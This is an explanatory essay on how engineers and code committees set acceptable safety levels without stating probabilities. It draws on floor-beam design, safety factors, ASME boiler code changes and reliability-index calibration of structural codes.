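# Professional and Engineering Judgment as a Source of Acceptable Safety Levels

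## What does it mean to let professionals decide how safe is safe enough?

Professional judgment, as a way of managing risk, means letting trained practitioners decide how safe a technology should be, based on their experience and what their colleagues accept as good work. When the practitioners are engineers, this is usually called engineering judgment. Engineers chose the thickness of boiler plate and the height of sea walls this way, mostly without writing down a probability that anyone would be hurt. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) now rely heavily on the judgment of their own staff when they release a model.

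Choosing a steel beam for an office floor is a simple case. The beam spans 20 feet and carries a strip of floor 8 feet wide. The engineer first works out the load. Suppose the floor weighs 50 pounds per square foot, and the local building code requires an allowance of another 50 for people, desks and filing cabinets, which engineers call the live load. The total is 100 pounds per square foot, or 800 pounds per foot of beam. For a beam resting on a support at each end, the greatest bending moment is wL²/8, where w is the load per foot and L is the span. This gives 800 × 20² / 8 = 40,000 foot-pounds, or 480,000 inch-pounds. The engineer divides this by the stress the code permits in steel, say 20,000 pounds per square inch, to get a required section modulus of 24 cubic inches. The section modulus measures how well the shape of a cross-section resists bending. The engineer then looks in a catalogue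 for the lightest beam with at least that value and writes its designation on the drawing.

This arithmetic determines how much risk the people on and under the floor will bear, although it includes no probability. With a permitted stress of 24,000 pounds per square inch, a beam of 20 cubic inches would have passed. That beam would be lighter and cheaper, but somewhat more likely to fail if a tenant filled the room with paper archives. The office workers will never hear of these figures, and for the most part the engineer did not choose them.

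In the 1920s, a committee chose the minimum live loads and permitted stresses that the US Department of Commerce recommended for building codes. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, accepted the department's Building Code Committee's report on live loads in December 1924. Eighteen months later, the same committee covered permitted stresses in *Recommended Building Code Requirements for Working Stresses in Building Materials* (1926). Its seven members included an architect from Minneapolis and the chair, a consulting engineer for the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' body. Hoover ordered the live-load report published in a series on the elimination of waste. A minimum load set too high makes builders across the country pay for unnecessary steel, while one set too low lets floors fail.

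### Hazard, risk and acceptable risk

A hazard is something that can do harm, such as a loaded floor above people's heads. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and analysts often multiply the two. A floor with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of collapsing and killing ten people carries an expected loss of 0.0001 deaths a year. A floor with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing one person carries the same expected loss, but many people would not regard the two as equally bad. Even if risk can be measured, someone must first decide whether this product is the right measure. The National Academies hold that judgments enter into any understanding of risk, and point to writers, among them Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, who doubt that risk is a measurable physical quantity at all.

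"Acceptable risk" is the harder term. The standard treatment is *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission by Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic, Ralph Keeney and Stephen Derby, who also wrote a book on the subject, *Acceptable risk* (Cambridge University Press, 1981). Their central claim is that an acceptable-risk problem is a decision problem, in which people choose among options and a risk is acceptable only as part of the option they choose.

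Suppose the engineer can buy one of three beams. The lightest costs $1,000 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during the life of the building. The middle one costs $1,200 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the heaviest costs $3,000 and has a 1 in 120,000 chance. Most owners would probably buy the middle beam, which makes 1 in 100,000 the acceptable risk for this decision, even though it is not the lowest available and the owners may not be happy with it. If a steel mill then introduces a better alloy, and a $1,200 beam made from it has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of failing, nobody has a reason to buy the old middle beam. Its risk is no longer acceptable, although the beam itself has not changed. The choice also depends on values, since an owner who places a very high monetary value on a life might buy the heaviest of the original three.

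Fischhoff and colleagues conclude that no single all-purpose number can express a society's acceptable risk. The acceptable level depends on which alternatives are being considered, what people believe about them and what they care about.

Everyday behaviour fits this account. In his later article *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) gives the example of a driver who sets out on a trip knowing its dangers. The same driver may accept more danger to pass a slow car, and on another night may delay driving home until well after the bars have closed, so the level of risk they accept changes with the situation. Fischhoff suggests that it might be best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk" because people so easily lose sight of the decision's context. He notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive preferred "tolerable" for risks that people put up with until a better trade-off becomes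 available.

Fischhoff recounts that the US Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the standards of government and independent bodies while working out how to comply with a court ruling on vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical. The agency ran into the same difficulty, finding no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in every case and under every programme. Instead, it listed considerations including whether the harm is reversible, whether the people exposed had agreed to the exposure and what the alternatives are.

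Fischhoff acknowledges that a fixed number still has real advantages. A designer gets a clear target. A regulator can settle the question of values once and leave technical staff to check compliance, without a new political argument over each plant. Members of the public can see whether the authorities are protecting them without having to learn the chemistry. These advantages are largest where thousands of similar decisions involve much the same options. One live-load figure, for example, can serve for nearly all ordinary office floors, because the alternatives hardly vary from building to building. Problems arise when people apply a number from one kind of decision to another where the benefits or the alternatives are different.

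Another question is whose options count. In the beam example, the owner saves the money and the clerk downstairs bears the risk. This can pass a cost-benefit analysis as long as total benefits exceed total costs. In 1994 Fischhoff proposed a stricter test, under which a technology's risk is acceptable for society if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member. He compares a middle-aged worker who moved to the gate of a chemical plant for cheap housing and a short commute with a child living there whose parents could not afford to leave when the plant arrived. A limit on individual risk treats them alike, although only the worker got something in return. Taken literally, the test would block almost any technology, since somebody nearly always loses, and Fischhoff allows for compromises and for compensating those who would lose. He offers the principle for regulators, but it is also relevant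 to professional decisions, because an engineer who picks a beam also decides how costs and dangers are distributed, usually without having been asked to.

### Three ways of deciding

Fischhoff and colleagues sort the methods for making such choices into three approaches. In professional judgment, technical experts devise the solution. In what they call bootstrapping, people use the risks a society has tolerated in the past as a guide to the ones it should accept next. In formal analysis, analysts model the problem explicitly, usually as a cost-benefit or decision analysis, and calculate which option is best.

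The three overlap in practice. An engineer may look up accident records or calculate failure probabilities before choosing. The decision is still one of professional judgment because the engineer weighs these things and makes the final decision, partly using knowledge that he or she could not fully put into words.

The study identifies five difficulties that any of the approaches has to deal with, and the beam shows how a profession handles them. The definition of the problem is uncertain, since the client asked for a beam but a smaller office or a ground-floor archive might have been better. The facts are uncertain because nobody knows how heavy the worst load will be. Somebody has to make a value judgment in weighing the price of steel against a life. People behave unpredictably, as the tenant with the archives does. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether the decision was good. A floor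 that has stood for ten years is weak evidence that its margin was right, since a much flimsier floor might also be standing. The design engineer spends little time on these difficulties because the committee that wrote the code has already dealt with most of them, and the engineer uses the results as two figures in a table.

Letting professionals set acceptable safety levels is efficient, but it also means that value judgments pass for technical ones. Fischhoff and colleagues think this happens with every method. They regard the search for an objective method as doomed and call the choice of a method a political decision with a message about "who should rule and what should matter." Choosing professional judgment fairly plainly implies that experts should rule, within limits that others set.

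### Where professional standards come from

Three main kinds of standards guide professionals. Some are unstated norms, such as a design office's habit of choosing the next size up when a beam only just passes. Others are written standards from professional bodies or government rules with legal force.

The second and third sources are hard to separate. The Department of Commerce listed Ira Woolson, who chaired the committee behind the 1926 report on stresses, as a member of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the American Society for Testing Materials, the National Fire Protection Association and the American Concrete Institute. The report came from a government department, but much of the judgment in it must have come from the professions.

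Standards also differ in what they govern, and the office floor can supply an example of each kind:

- Ethical standards govern how professionals treat clients and the public. An engineer who discovers that a beam already in place is too weak has a duty to report it, even if the client would prefer silence.
- Quality standards govern the care that goes into the work, for instance a rule that a second engineer must check the calculation.
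- Technical standards govern the design itself. The maximum permitted stress in the steel is one.
- Performance standards govern the result and leave the means to the designer. A common one limits the sag of a floor under its live load to 1/360 of the span, which for a 20-foot beam is two-thirds of an inch.

The difference between technical and performance standards matters most for safety levels. An inspector can check compliance with a technical standard using a drawing and a ruler, but the standard ties designers to the materials its drafters had in mind. A performance standard allows a new material if someone can predict or test how the finished product will behave. In principle, a committee could write a performance standard as a maximum probability of collapse, but for most of the history of building, committees specified stresses and safety factors instead (a safety factor is the ratio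 of the load a part can bear to the load it is designed to carry).

### Judging the three approaches

Fischhoff and colleagues compare the three approaches using seven criteria. An approach should be comprehensive, which means it addresses all of the difficulties and not just the tractable ones. It should be logically sound, and practical enough for people to apply with the time and money they have. It should be open to evaluation, so that outsiders can see how the decision was made and find mistakes in it. It should also be politically acceptable, compatible with existing institutions and conducive to learning, so that society makes better decisions in the future.

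They then rated how well each approach meets each criterion, and considered how one might choose among the approaches for different decisions. In their view, none of the three is always reliable, because each covers some features of the problem and leaves out others, and so favours particular interests and solutions. The ratings are the opinions of the study's five authors, who were not quite neutral, since Keeney had co-written a well-known book on decision analysis, which belongs to one of the rival approaches.

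Professional judgment is only partly open to evaluation, even in a routine case such as the design of a floor beam. An outsider can check the engineer's arithmetic against the code, but cannot tell from the drawing why the committee that wrote the code permitted one stress and not another. How practical it is to rely on professionals probably depends on the decision. Beam design has trained engineers, an established code and a long record of how floors have performed. For a new technology, there may be nobody with comparable experience, and the decision also includes whether society wants the technology at all. Fischhoff and colleagues warn that even the most knowledgeable experts may not fully understand a new and complex hazard, and that training in one discipline can narrow what they see. People outside the profession may then know things about the hazard that the experts have missed.

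## How do design codes and safety factors set a level of risk without stating it?

The permitted stress in the floor-beam example included a safety factor, although the engineer never had to think about it. If the steel begins to stretch permanently, or yield, at 33,000 pounds per square inch, a permitted stress of 20,000 gives a factor of 33,000 / 20,000 = 1.65, and the cheaper alternative of 24,000 gives 1.375. A committee that picks one of these stresses also picks a level of risk, but only the stress appears in the code.

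Most safety factors are ratios of loads. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) also mentions factors that compare lifetimes, as well as safety margins, which engineers add instead of multiplying, such as the minimum distance between aircraft. One part may need several factors, such as one against permanent bending and another against fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under repeated loads.

### What the factor covers

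The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson draws on standard accounts of structural mechanics to list five things that safety factors should compensate for: loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, imperfect theories of how a part fails, ways of failing that nobody knows about yet, and human error, such as a mistake in the design calculations or a bad weld.

Engineers can measure the first two, for example by pulling a hundred steel samples apart and plotting their strengths. But failures come from the extremes, where there are hardly any data. Suppose a poorly controlled steel has an average strength of 400 megapascals (MPa) and a standard deviation of 60 MPa. If the strengths follow the normal bell curve, about 25% of pieces fall below 360 MPa. If they follow a lognormal curve, which has the same average and spread but is slightly lopsided, about 26% do. Few test programmes could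 detect this difference. Yet the chance of a piece weaker than 200 MPa is about 1 in 2,300 on the normal curve and about 1 in 410,000 on the lognormal. Hansson calls this problem "distribution arbitrariness" and considers it a major reason why engineers use safety factors even for failures that they would in theory prefer to treat with probabilities.

The other three items are harder still because they concern errors in the engineer's theory and its application. Hansson points out that it is difficult to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. In his hypothetical example, a builder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and a risk analysis puts the cost of lifeboats at over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson would still have the naval engineer fit the lifeboats, since a mistake in the analysis could be disastrous. A safety factor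 similarly gives a single part extra strength for events the model leaves out.

This seems right as an argument for having some reserve, but it does not establish how large the reserve should be. If nobody can put a probability on unknown failures, nobody can show that a factor of 4 covers them and a factor of 3 does not. In the encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, Hansson compares the problem to that of a tree, which survives storms better with a thick trunk but may lose light to a thinner, taller neighbour. He describes the factor as a way to implement a chosen balance between safety and cost.

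The entry also describes a safety factor from toxicology. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed setting the acceptable daily intake of a food additive for people at one hundredth of a dose that did no harm to laboratory animals. Toxicologists still widely use this factor, but they cannot say exactly how much it reduces risk because they do not know how harm varies with dose at very low doses.

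*Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors*, a paper that argues against the common approach, disputes the fifth item on the list. According to the paper, human error causes the great majority of structural failures, and safety factors by their nature do not cover it. Each position is probably right about different mistakes. A factor of 4 easily covers a load underestimated by a fifth or a plate rolled a millimetre too thin, but it does little for a boiler whose operator has wired the safety valve shut. The paper's objection applies best to factors derived purely from statistics on loads and materials, since those statistics do not include draughtsmen's errors.

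In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson conclude that probabilistic risk assessment complements safety factors and is particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures.

### From one number to many

Builders have presumably always added extra strength for safety, but explicit numerical safety factors are fairly recent. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the term comes from W. J. M. Rankine's *A Manual of Applied Mechanics* (1858). Hansson reports that the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s.

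Safety factors came more from experience than from derivation. Galambos, a professor of civil engineering at Washington University in St. Louis, writes that they evolved from the past successes and failures of structures and from research on how structures behave. In his view, their values are only the profession's "judgment of a factor which assures safety most of the time," although they look deterministic and seem to imply absolute safety.

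For a long time the safety factor was a single number. *A history of the safety factors* (2011), an article in *The Structural Engineer*, reports that British code writers included it in the permissible stresses for convenience. The article also notes that this looks strange today, when engineers calculate loads and stresses to a precision of 0.01% and then add a margin of 50 to 100%.

A single safety factor applies the same margin to loads that are easy to predict, such as the weight of a concrete floor, and loads that are not, such as the weight of the floor's future contents (the live load). Partial factors give each uncertain quantity its own multiplier. Suppose a code requires 1.2 on the floor's own weight and 1.6 on the live load. A floor that weighs 150 pounds per square foot and carries a live load of 50 then needs strength for 1.2 × 150 + 1.6 × 50 = 260 pounds per square foot, or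 1.3 times the expected total. A floor that weighs 50 and carries a live load of 150 needs strength for 300, or 1.5 times the same total. The second floor gets more margin because more of its load is hard to predict.

Beal, in *Limit State at 40*, dates the serious development of this method to 1953, when engineers founded the European Committee for Concrete. Parts of Eastern Europe changed their design rules earlier. Szalai and Lenkei (1992), in *Hungarian Experience in Structural Design Coding*, report that the Soviet Union in 1938 kept a single overall factor but varied it between 1.5 and 2.4, depending on the loads and the kind of failure. Hungary introduced partial factors for reinforced concrete in December 1950. Under its code, the designer divided a material's average strength by 1 + 3s, where s is the material's relative scatter, and made some other adjustments. The divisor was therefore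 1.15 for a material with 5% scatter and 1.6 for one with 20%.

Hungarian authorities had published new rules based on permissible stresses only a year before the reform, and leading engineers had reservations about replacing them. The reform's main advocate, the engineer Menyhárd, won approval by citing Soviet experience, which carried political weight in Budapest. In Moscow in 1952, opponents of a similar draft argued that it would confuse engineers and perhaps cause economic damage. Its author, A. A. Gvozdev, pointed to two Hungarian graduate students in the room and said that Hungary had used the method for two years without difficulty. The Soviet Union adopted it in 1955. Reformers in each country had cited the other country's experience, but two years without difficulty is not much evidence about buildings meant to stand for decades.

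Szalai and Lenkei conclude that engineers accept the method only under economic or political pressure. Szalai took part in some of these disputes, so this may be a little unfair to his opponents. The pressure did affect safety, because the authorities wanted to save material and the resulting codes generally allowed more risk than later international recommendations. Designers often compensated by adding their own margins.

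Unusually, some Hungarian researchers stated a probability. They calculated the economically best chance of failure as 1 / (80δ), where δ is a damage coefficient that reflects the cost of a failure relative to the cost of the structure. For blocks of flats and offices they set δ at 125, which gives 1 / 10,000. For lesser failures such as excessive cracking or sagging they used 2.5, which gives 1 / 200. Someone still has to choose δ, but a reader who thinks 125 is too low can substitute another value and recalculate the probability, which a bare safety factor of 2 doesn't allow.

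Szalai and Lenkei accept these levels only where things statistics cannot handle, such as errors in the structural model, matter little. They propose a partial return to a single safety factor, with extra multipliers that the designer sets by judgment.

### Boilers

A failed boiler can level a building, and nineteenth-century boilers failed often. In March 1905 one exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed dozens of people. Massachusetts wrote rules for boilers within a few years. Other states began to write their own, so manufacturers faced a different standard in each state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee to draft a common code, which its council adopted in 1914. That code is now the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, and the 1914 date still appears at the front of its supplements, ASME's *Code Cases*.

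In a cylinder of radius r, an internal pressure p pushes the two lengthwise halves apart with a force of 2pr per unit of length. Two strips of wall, each of thickness t, hold the halves together, so the stress in the wall is 2pr / 2t, or pr/t. The designer makes the wall thick enough to keep this stress at or below the tensile strength of the steel (the stress at which it breaks) divided by the safety factor.

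For a radius of 500 mm, a pressure of 2 MPa and a steel strength of 400 MPa, a factor of 4 permits a stress of 100 MPa. The wall must then be 2 × 500 / 100 = 10 mm thick. The table repeats the calculation for the three factors that ASME has used in the main rules for boilers and pressure vessels.

| Factor on tensile strength | Permitted stress (MPa) | Wall thickness (mm) | Calculated bursting pressure (MPa) | Steel per metre of length (kg) |
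| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 80 | 12.5 | 10 | 312 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 8 | 249 |
| 3.5 | 114.3 | 8.75 | 7 | 218 |

The calculation for a real vessel needs corrections, especially for the joints. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Title 41*, inspectors calculate the allowed pressure in a non-standard boiler from the plate's thickness and tensile strength, the boiler's diameter, the factor of safety and the efficiency of the lengthwise joint. If the joint in the example has only 85% of the plate's strength, the wall must be about 11.8 mm thick instead of 10 mm.

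The original safety factor was 5. By the usual account, ASME first allowed a factor of 4 during the Second World War, when steel was scarce, and made the change permanent in the early 1950s. Since the steel was no stronger than before, the wartime change appears to have been a decision to accept thinner walls in order to save steel.

The reasons for the next reduction, in the 1999 Addenda to the 1998 edition, were more technical. The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000), a consultancy's newsletter item, summarises the explanation ASME gave in its magazine. Over the previous half century, steelmaking, welding and methods of inspecting metal without damaging it had improved, and engineers had learned more about how steel resists cracking. ASME therefore lowered the factor from 4 to 3.5 for power boilers and for the main class of pressure vessels.

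Some vessels gained less than the table suggests, because ASME did not change a separate factor of 1.5 on yield strength, and designers must satisfy both limits. If the 400 MPa steel yields at 160 MPa, the second limit is 160 / 1.5, so the permitted stress rises only from 100 to about 107 MPa. The committee also made no change at temperatures high enough for metal to stretch slowly under a constant load.

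With the same steel, welds and inspectors, a thinner wall raises the risk, since the vessel in the example would burst at 7 MPa instead of 8. ASME's explanation was essentially that steel, welds and inspection had all improved. If these improvements exactly made up for losing an eighth of the wall, the risk did not change. If they more than made up for it, a vessel built in 2000 was safer than one from 1960 despite its thinner wall, and if they fell short, it was more dangerous. The reasons in the newsletter do not show which happened, because they include no probability of bursting before or after the change.

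The committee also made a value judgment. It could have kept the factor at 4 and used the whole benefit of better steel and welding to lower the risk to people near boilers. Instead, it allowed manufacturers to take at least part of the benefit as a saving, about 31 kg of steel per metre in the example. That may well have been sensible, since resources used for unneeded steel cannot go to anything else. But the committee traded steel against risk without having to say how much risk it was accepting.

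When an ASME special committee drew up rules for vessels with a detailed stress analysis, it reasoned that designers who knew the local stresses could use a smaller safety factor, because the larger one had reflected ignorance.

### How a committee makes a rule

A change to the boiler code starts as a proposal, perhaps from a manufacturer who wants to use a new alloy or an engineer who has found a gap in the rules. The code committee, which has no research programme of its own, has drawn on its members' experience and on outside studies, many of them from a research committee that makers and users of pressure vessels funded by subscription.

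The members then vote. ASME's *Rules for Construction of Power Boilers* (2008) describes the approving committee as balanced, so that people from "competent and concerned interests" have a chance to take part. Members may have test results, accident records and cost estimates, but there is no formula for combining these into a margin. Fischhoff and colleagues report Knoll's 1979 finding that the overall margin of safety rests on the consolidated judgment of the code committee. Partial factors make the separate allowances visible, but someone still has to look at the resulting structure and decide whether it is strong enough. Committees can check that decision against older designs by calculating a reliability index, which measures the average margin relative to its scatter.

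Outsiders can comment before a rule becomes final. For years the boiler committee printed its proposals in *Mechanical Engineering*, the society's magazine, and invited anyone interested to study them. A second body also has to approve the committee's decisions. In 2014, the committee considered one batch of code cases on August 22, and ASME's Board on Pressure Technology Codes and Standards approved it on November 5. The committee also interprets existing rules. Some of its volunteers misused that power against a competitor, which led to the US Supreme Court case *ASME v. Hydrolevel*.

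At this stage the rule is still only the opinion of a private society. It gains legal force when a legislature or agency adopts it, usually by referring to a particular edition. The law can then fall behind as the committee issues new editions. US federal pipeline regulations refer to older editions of the boiler code, so the Department of Transportation paid Oak Ridge National Laboratory for a comparison. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) uses the earlier editions as the baseline for evaluating the new rules on materials, design, fabrication, inspection and testing. Such an evaluation can show that a new vessel is about as safe as an old one without anyone stating how safe the old one was.

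Governments can also reject part of what a committee offers. After the change to 3.5, the boiler board in one US state worried that owners would use the higher permitted stresses to raise the pressure in old vessels or to keep running vessels whose walls had worn thin. It barred them from using the new values for existing equipment. An old vessel might contain none of the better steel and welding that justified the change.

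The rules still leave room for individual judgment. They do not cover every detail of a boiler, so the manufacturer supplies the missing details and an authorized inspector decides whether to accept them.

Engineers revising a code learn more from failures than from successes. When a vessel bursts, investigators can examine the pieces and ask whether the margin was too small. Finding out that a margin was too large is much harder. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* contrasts buildings with pipe networks and spillways, whose performance engineers can observe fairly easily. Engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a building or, since most buildings never collapse, its real reserve of strength. A boiler committee considering lowering the safety factor from 3.5 to 3 would have the same problem with its long record of vessels that had not burst.

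## How much risk was hidden in the codes?

Engineers can estimate a building's reserve of strength without observing it if they know how much its materials and loads vary. Structural engineers began to develop methods for doing this in the late 1960s, and by 1980 they had calculated the chances of failure that many existing codes implied. They usually expressed these chances as a reliability index.

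Suppose the strength R of a part and the load S on it vary independently, and both follow the normal bell curve. The part fails when the margin, R − S, falls below zero. The average margin is the mean strength minus the mean load. Because the variances of independent quantities add, the standard deviation of the margin is the square root of the summed variances. The reliability index, usually written β, is the average margin divided by that standard deviation:

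β = (mean of R − mean of S) / √(σR² + σS²)

Here σR and σS are the standard deviations of strength and load. With an index of 3, the average margin lies three standard deviations above the point of failure. The margin also follows a bell curve, so a standard table gives the chance of failure, which is about 16% for an index of 1, 2.3% for 2, 0.13% for 3 and 0.003% for 4. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) gives a rough rule for this range, that the chance of failure is about 10 to the power of minus β, or about 1 in 1,000 for an index of 3.

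Two designs with the same safety factor can have very different indices. Suppose both have a mean strength of 150 and a mean load of 100, which gives a factor of 1.5. In the first, the standard deviations are 15 for strength and 20 for load, so the margin has a standard deviation of √(225 + 400) = 25. The index is 50 / 25 = 2, and the chance of failure is about 2.3%. In the second, the standard deviations are 6 and 8, so the margin has a standard deviation of √(36 + 64) = 10. The index is 5, and the chance of failure is about 3 in 10 million. The first design is roughly 80,000 times as likely to fail. To reach an index of 5 with the same scatter, it would need a mean strength of 225, or a safety factor of 2.25.

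### The American calibration of 1980

In the late 1970s, American committees for steel, concrete and other materials were moving separately towards codes based on probability. Most buildings mix materials, so designers risked having to use several incompatible sets of loads. Bruce Ellingwood, an engineer at the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), invited Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell to join him in the summer of 1979 and work out one common set. The bureau published their results as *NBS Special Publication 577* (1980).

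The team used code calibration, which means choosing the numbers in a new code so that its designs are about as reliable as those under the old one. They first collected statistics on loads and on the strength of beams, columns and walls. Then they took typical members that just satisfied the existing codes and calculated each one's reliability index over 50 years. They used the results to choose target indices, then searched for the load factors that would bring new designs closest to those targets.

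The indices ranged from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to over 7 for certain masonry walls. The table gives some typical values and the chance of failure each would imply on the normal curve.

| Member | Main load | Index | Implied chance in 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brick wall, inspected during construction | Floor | 7.4 | 1 in 15 trillion |
| The same wall, uninspected | Floor | 4.7 | 1 in 770,000 |
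| Reinforced concrete beam | Floor | 2.8 | 1 in 390 |
| Steel beam | Floor | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| Steel beam, Boston | Earthquake | 2.0 | 1 in 44 |
| Steel beam, Los Angeles | Earthquake | 1.5 | 1 in 15 |

The masonry rules were very cautious. In the team's data, inspected brick walls under a central load had, on average, more than five times their nominal strength. Probably no one intended a brick wall to be billions of times safer than a steel beam, but each committee had set margins for its own material without a common measure that would have revealed the difference.

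The team set a target reliability index of 3.0 for floor and snow loads, 2.5 for combinations with wind and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes. These imply chances of failure of about 1 in 740, 1 in 160 and 1 in 25 over 50 years. The team took the lower targets from existing practice, partly because structures did not seem to be having problems, and did not argue that society should accept more risk from earthquakes than from floor loads. They also suspected that actual safety under wind and earthquakes might be higher than calculated, since cladding and neighbouring members help to carry the load in ways their calculation left out.

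This reasoning is the weakest part of the calibration. Ellingwood himself later recalled, in *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, published by NIST (the bureau's present name), that investigations of disasters including Hurricane Camille in 1969 and the San Fernando earthquake in 1971 had revealed deficiencies in the codes' safety provisions. Those deficiencies may have had little to do with the load factors, but they make the codes' general record less reassuring. The team saw the difficulty. They invited the profession to justify the lower figures or raise them, and said their own report was the wrong place to settle the matter.

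The team also used judgment to set the load factors. They calculated that the best factor for a structure's own weight was about 1.10, but they chose 1.2 because they doubted that engineers would accept a factor as low as 1.10. For floor and snow loads, 1.6 and 1.7 both worked, and they chose 1.6 to give the committees for each material a little more freedom. They based the weights for different load combinations on their best estimates rather than extensive data. The new factors entered the national load standard in 1982, and decades later American designers still multiplied a floor's own weight by 1.2 and its live load by 1.6.

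### Different countries, different targets

Other countries published reliability targets around the same time. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) lists 3.0 for the United States, 3.3 for Belgium, 3.6 for the Netherlands, 4.2 for Scandinavia and more than 4 for the United Kingdom. A 1981 German study gave 4.7.

Much of this spread comes from the choice of period. The German figure of 4.7 applies to one year and implies a chance of failure of about 1.3 in a million. If the years are independent, the chance over 50 years is about 50 times as great, or roughly 1 in 15,000. That corresponds to an index of 3.8, which the same study gave as its 50-year value. The Scandinavian 4.2 is also a one-year figure, equivalent to about 3.2 over 50 years, which is much closer to the American 3.0.

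A difference remains between Germany and the United States. Over 50 years, the American index of 3.0 implies nearly twenty times the chance of failure that the German index of 3.8 does. But the index depends on the statistics that go into it, and two teams with different assumptions about wind or the scatter of steel strengths could calculate different indices for the same beam. The gap therefore doesn't show that German buildings were twenty times safer. To compare the actual safety of the two codes, someone would have to design the same building under both and analyse the results with the same data.

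The Eurocode, the common European design standard, later adopted the German values of 4.7 and 3.8 for its middle class of consequences. Over 50 years, it sets a value of 4.3 where a failure would be especially serious and 3.3 where it would matter less.

### Old judgments in numerical form

These calculations did not establish how much risk people should accept. Under the older American codes, a typical safety factor against yielding was 5/3, and Ellingwood writes that no one knew the corresponding risk of failure. His team calculated reliability indices for designs produced with such factors, took representative values as targets and derived new factors from them. A target of 3.0 therefore roughly reflects the level of safety that earlier committees had settled on without ever choosing a probability of failure.

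Calibrating a new code to old ones is close to bootstrapping, which takes past risks as a guide, and it has the same weakness. Calibration assumes that existing practice is about right on average. If the old codes wasted steel or exposed people in Los Angeles to too much danger, the new code will too.

There is still a good practical argument for taking the target from existing designs. Suppose the calculation overestimates the chance of failure tenfold because it leaves out the support a beam gets from adjoining members. If the error is the same for old and new designs, a new beam with the same reliability index as an old one will be about as safe. An engineer who instead took a target from outside, such as the death rate from road traffic, would carry the whole tenfold error into the design. The argument holds only while new structures resemble old ones, because with an unfamiliar material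 or arrangement the error may differ in size or even direction.

Calibration also exposed inconsistencies. Once walls and beams had indices on one scale, a committee could ask why they differed so much and reduce the differences without deciding what the average should be. The team expected new designs to be similar overall but more uniform.

The method spread to other structures. According to the National Academies' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation*, American bridge designers adopted an index of 3.5 over 75 years, while a calibration of offshore platforms produced values between 2.0 and 2.8 over 20 years. Some later standards state probabilities directly. The 2010 edition of the American load standard sets the acceptable yearly chance of failure at 3 in 100,000 where failure would be benign, and 7 in 10 million where it would be sudden and lead to widespread damage. Committees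 can also derive targets by weighing the cost of extra strength against expected losses. Köhler's *Target Reliability II* presents international values derived this way. But the National Academies concede that no one knows exactly what failure rate society would find acceptable for buildings and bridges.

### Calculated failures and real ones

The calculated probabilities agree poorly with the rate of actual collapses, partly because most collapses have causes that the calculation leaves out.

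In the 1970s, the Zurich researchers M. Matousek and J. Schneider studied the causes of structural failures and, according to Love (2011), found that gross errors can cause 80 to 90% of failures in buildings, bridges and other civil engineering structures. *Human Factors in Civil and Geotechnical Engineering Failures* cites Matousek's 1977 paper on a Swiss Federal Institute of Technology survey of 800 construction failures. A smaller study, *Analysis of subjective assessments of structural failures*, rated 23 major accidents and also found that human errors were the main causes.

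Such percentages depend on what investigators count as an error. If a roof falls under a record snowfall, one investigator may blame the weather and another the engineer who failed to allow for it. But even if errors caused well below 80% of failures, the usual calculation would miss a large part of the risk. If they cause 80 to 90%, ordinary variation in loads and materials causes at most 10 to 20%, so the total failure rate is at least five to ten times what a perfect model of that variation would predict.

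The second of the two designs above shows why. Its calculated chance of failure is about 3 in 10 million. Suppose that in one project out of 10,000, somebody makes a mistake that halves the part's strength and nobody catches it. That part has a mean strength of 75 against a mean load of 100, so it will almost certainly fail. Across all projects, the chance of failure is about 1 in 10,000, or about 350 times the calculated figure. Making every part 10% stronger would raise the calculated index from 5 to 6.5 and cut the calculated chance of failure to about 4 in 100 billion. The real rate would stay close to 1 in 10,000, because a part with half its intended strength would still usually fail.

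Other omissions make the calculated figures too high. With an index of 2.5, a steel floor beam has about a 1 in 160 chance of reaching its limit in 50 years. In an office block with 200 such beams, about one should reach its limit in that time, and in a city with 1,000 such blocks, more than 1,200 should. Nobody sees that many beams giving way. One reason is that "failure" here means that a single member reaches its calculated limit, which need not cause a collapse because other members can often take over part of the load. The National Academies estimate that a well-designed frame that can redistribute load in this way has about a one in a million chance per year of partial or total collapse, roughly a tenth of the figure for a single member.

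Since these errors run in opposite directions, a calculated probability might happen to match the observed rate of collapse without describing either kind of failure well. Engineers call such a probability notional. The National Bureau of Standards says it should be treated, at best, as a way to compare designs, not as the rate at which they will fail.

One of the bureau's own examples, a steel beam with a mean yield strength of 38,000 pounds per square inch and a known bending moment, shows how much the safety index depends on the method. An early version of the method gives an index of 3.97 if the engineer writes the condition for failure in terms of bending moments, and 4.28 if it is written in terms of stresses. A more advanced method, which removes this dependence and also allows for the lopsided distribution of steel strengths, gives 5.14. The lowest and highest of these indices correspond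 to failure probabilities of about 1 in 28,000 and 1 in 7 million.

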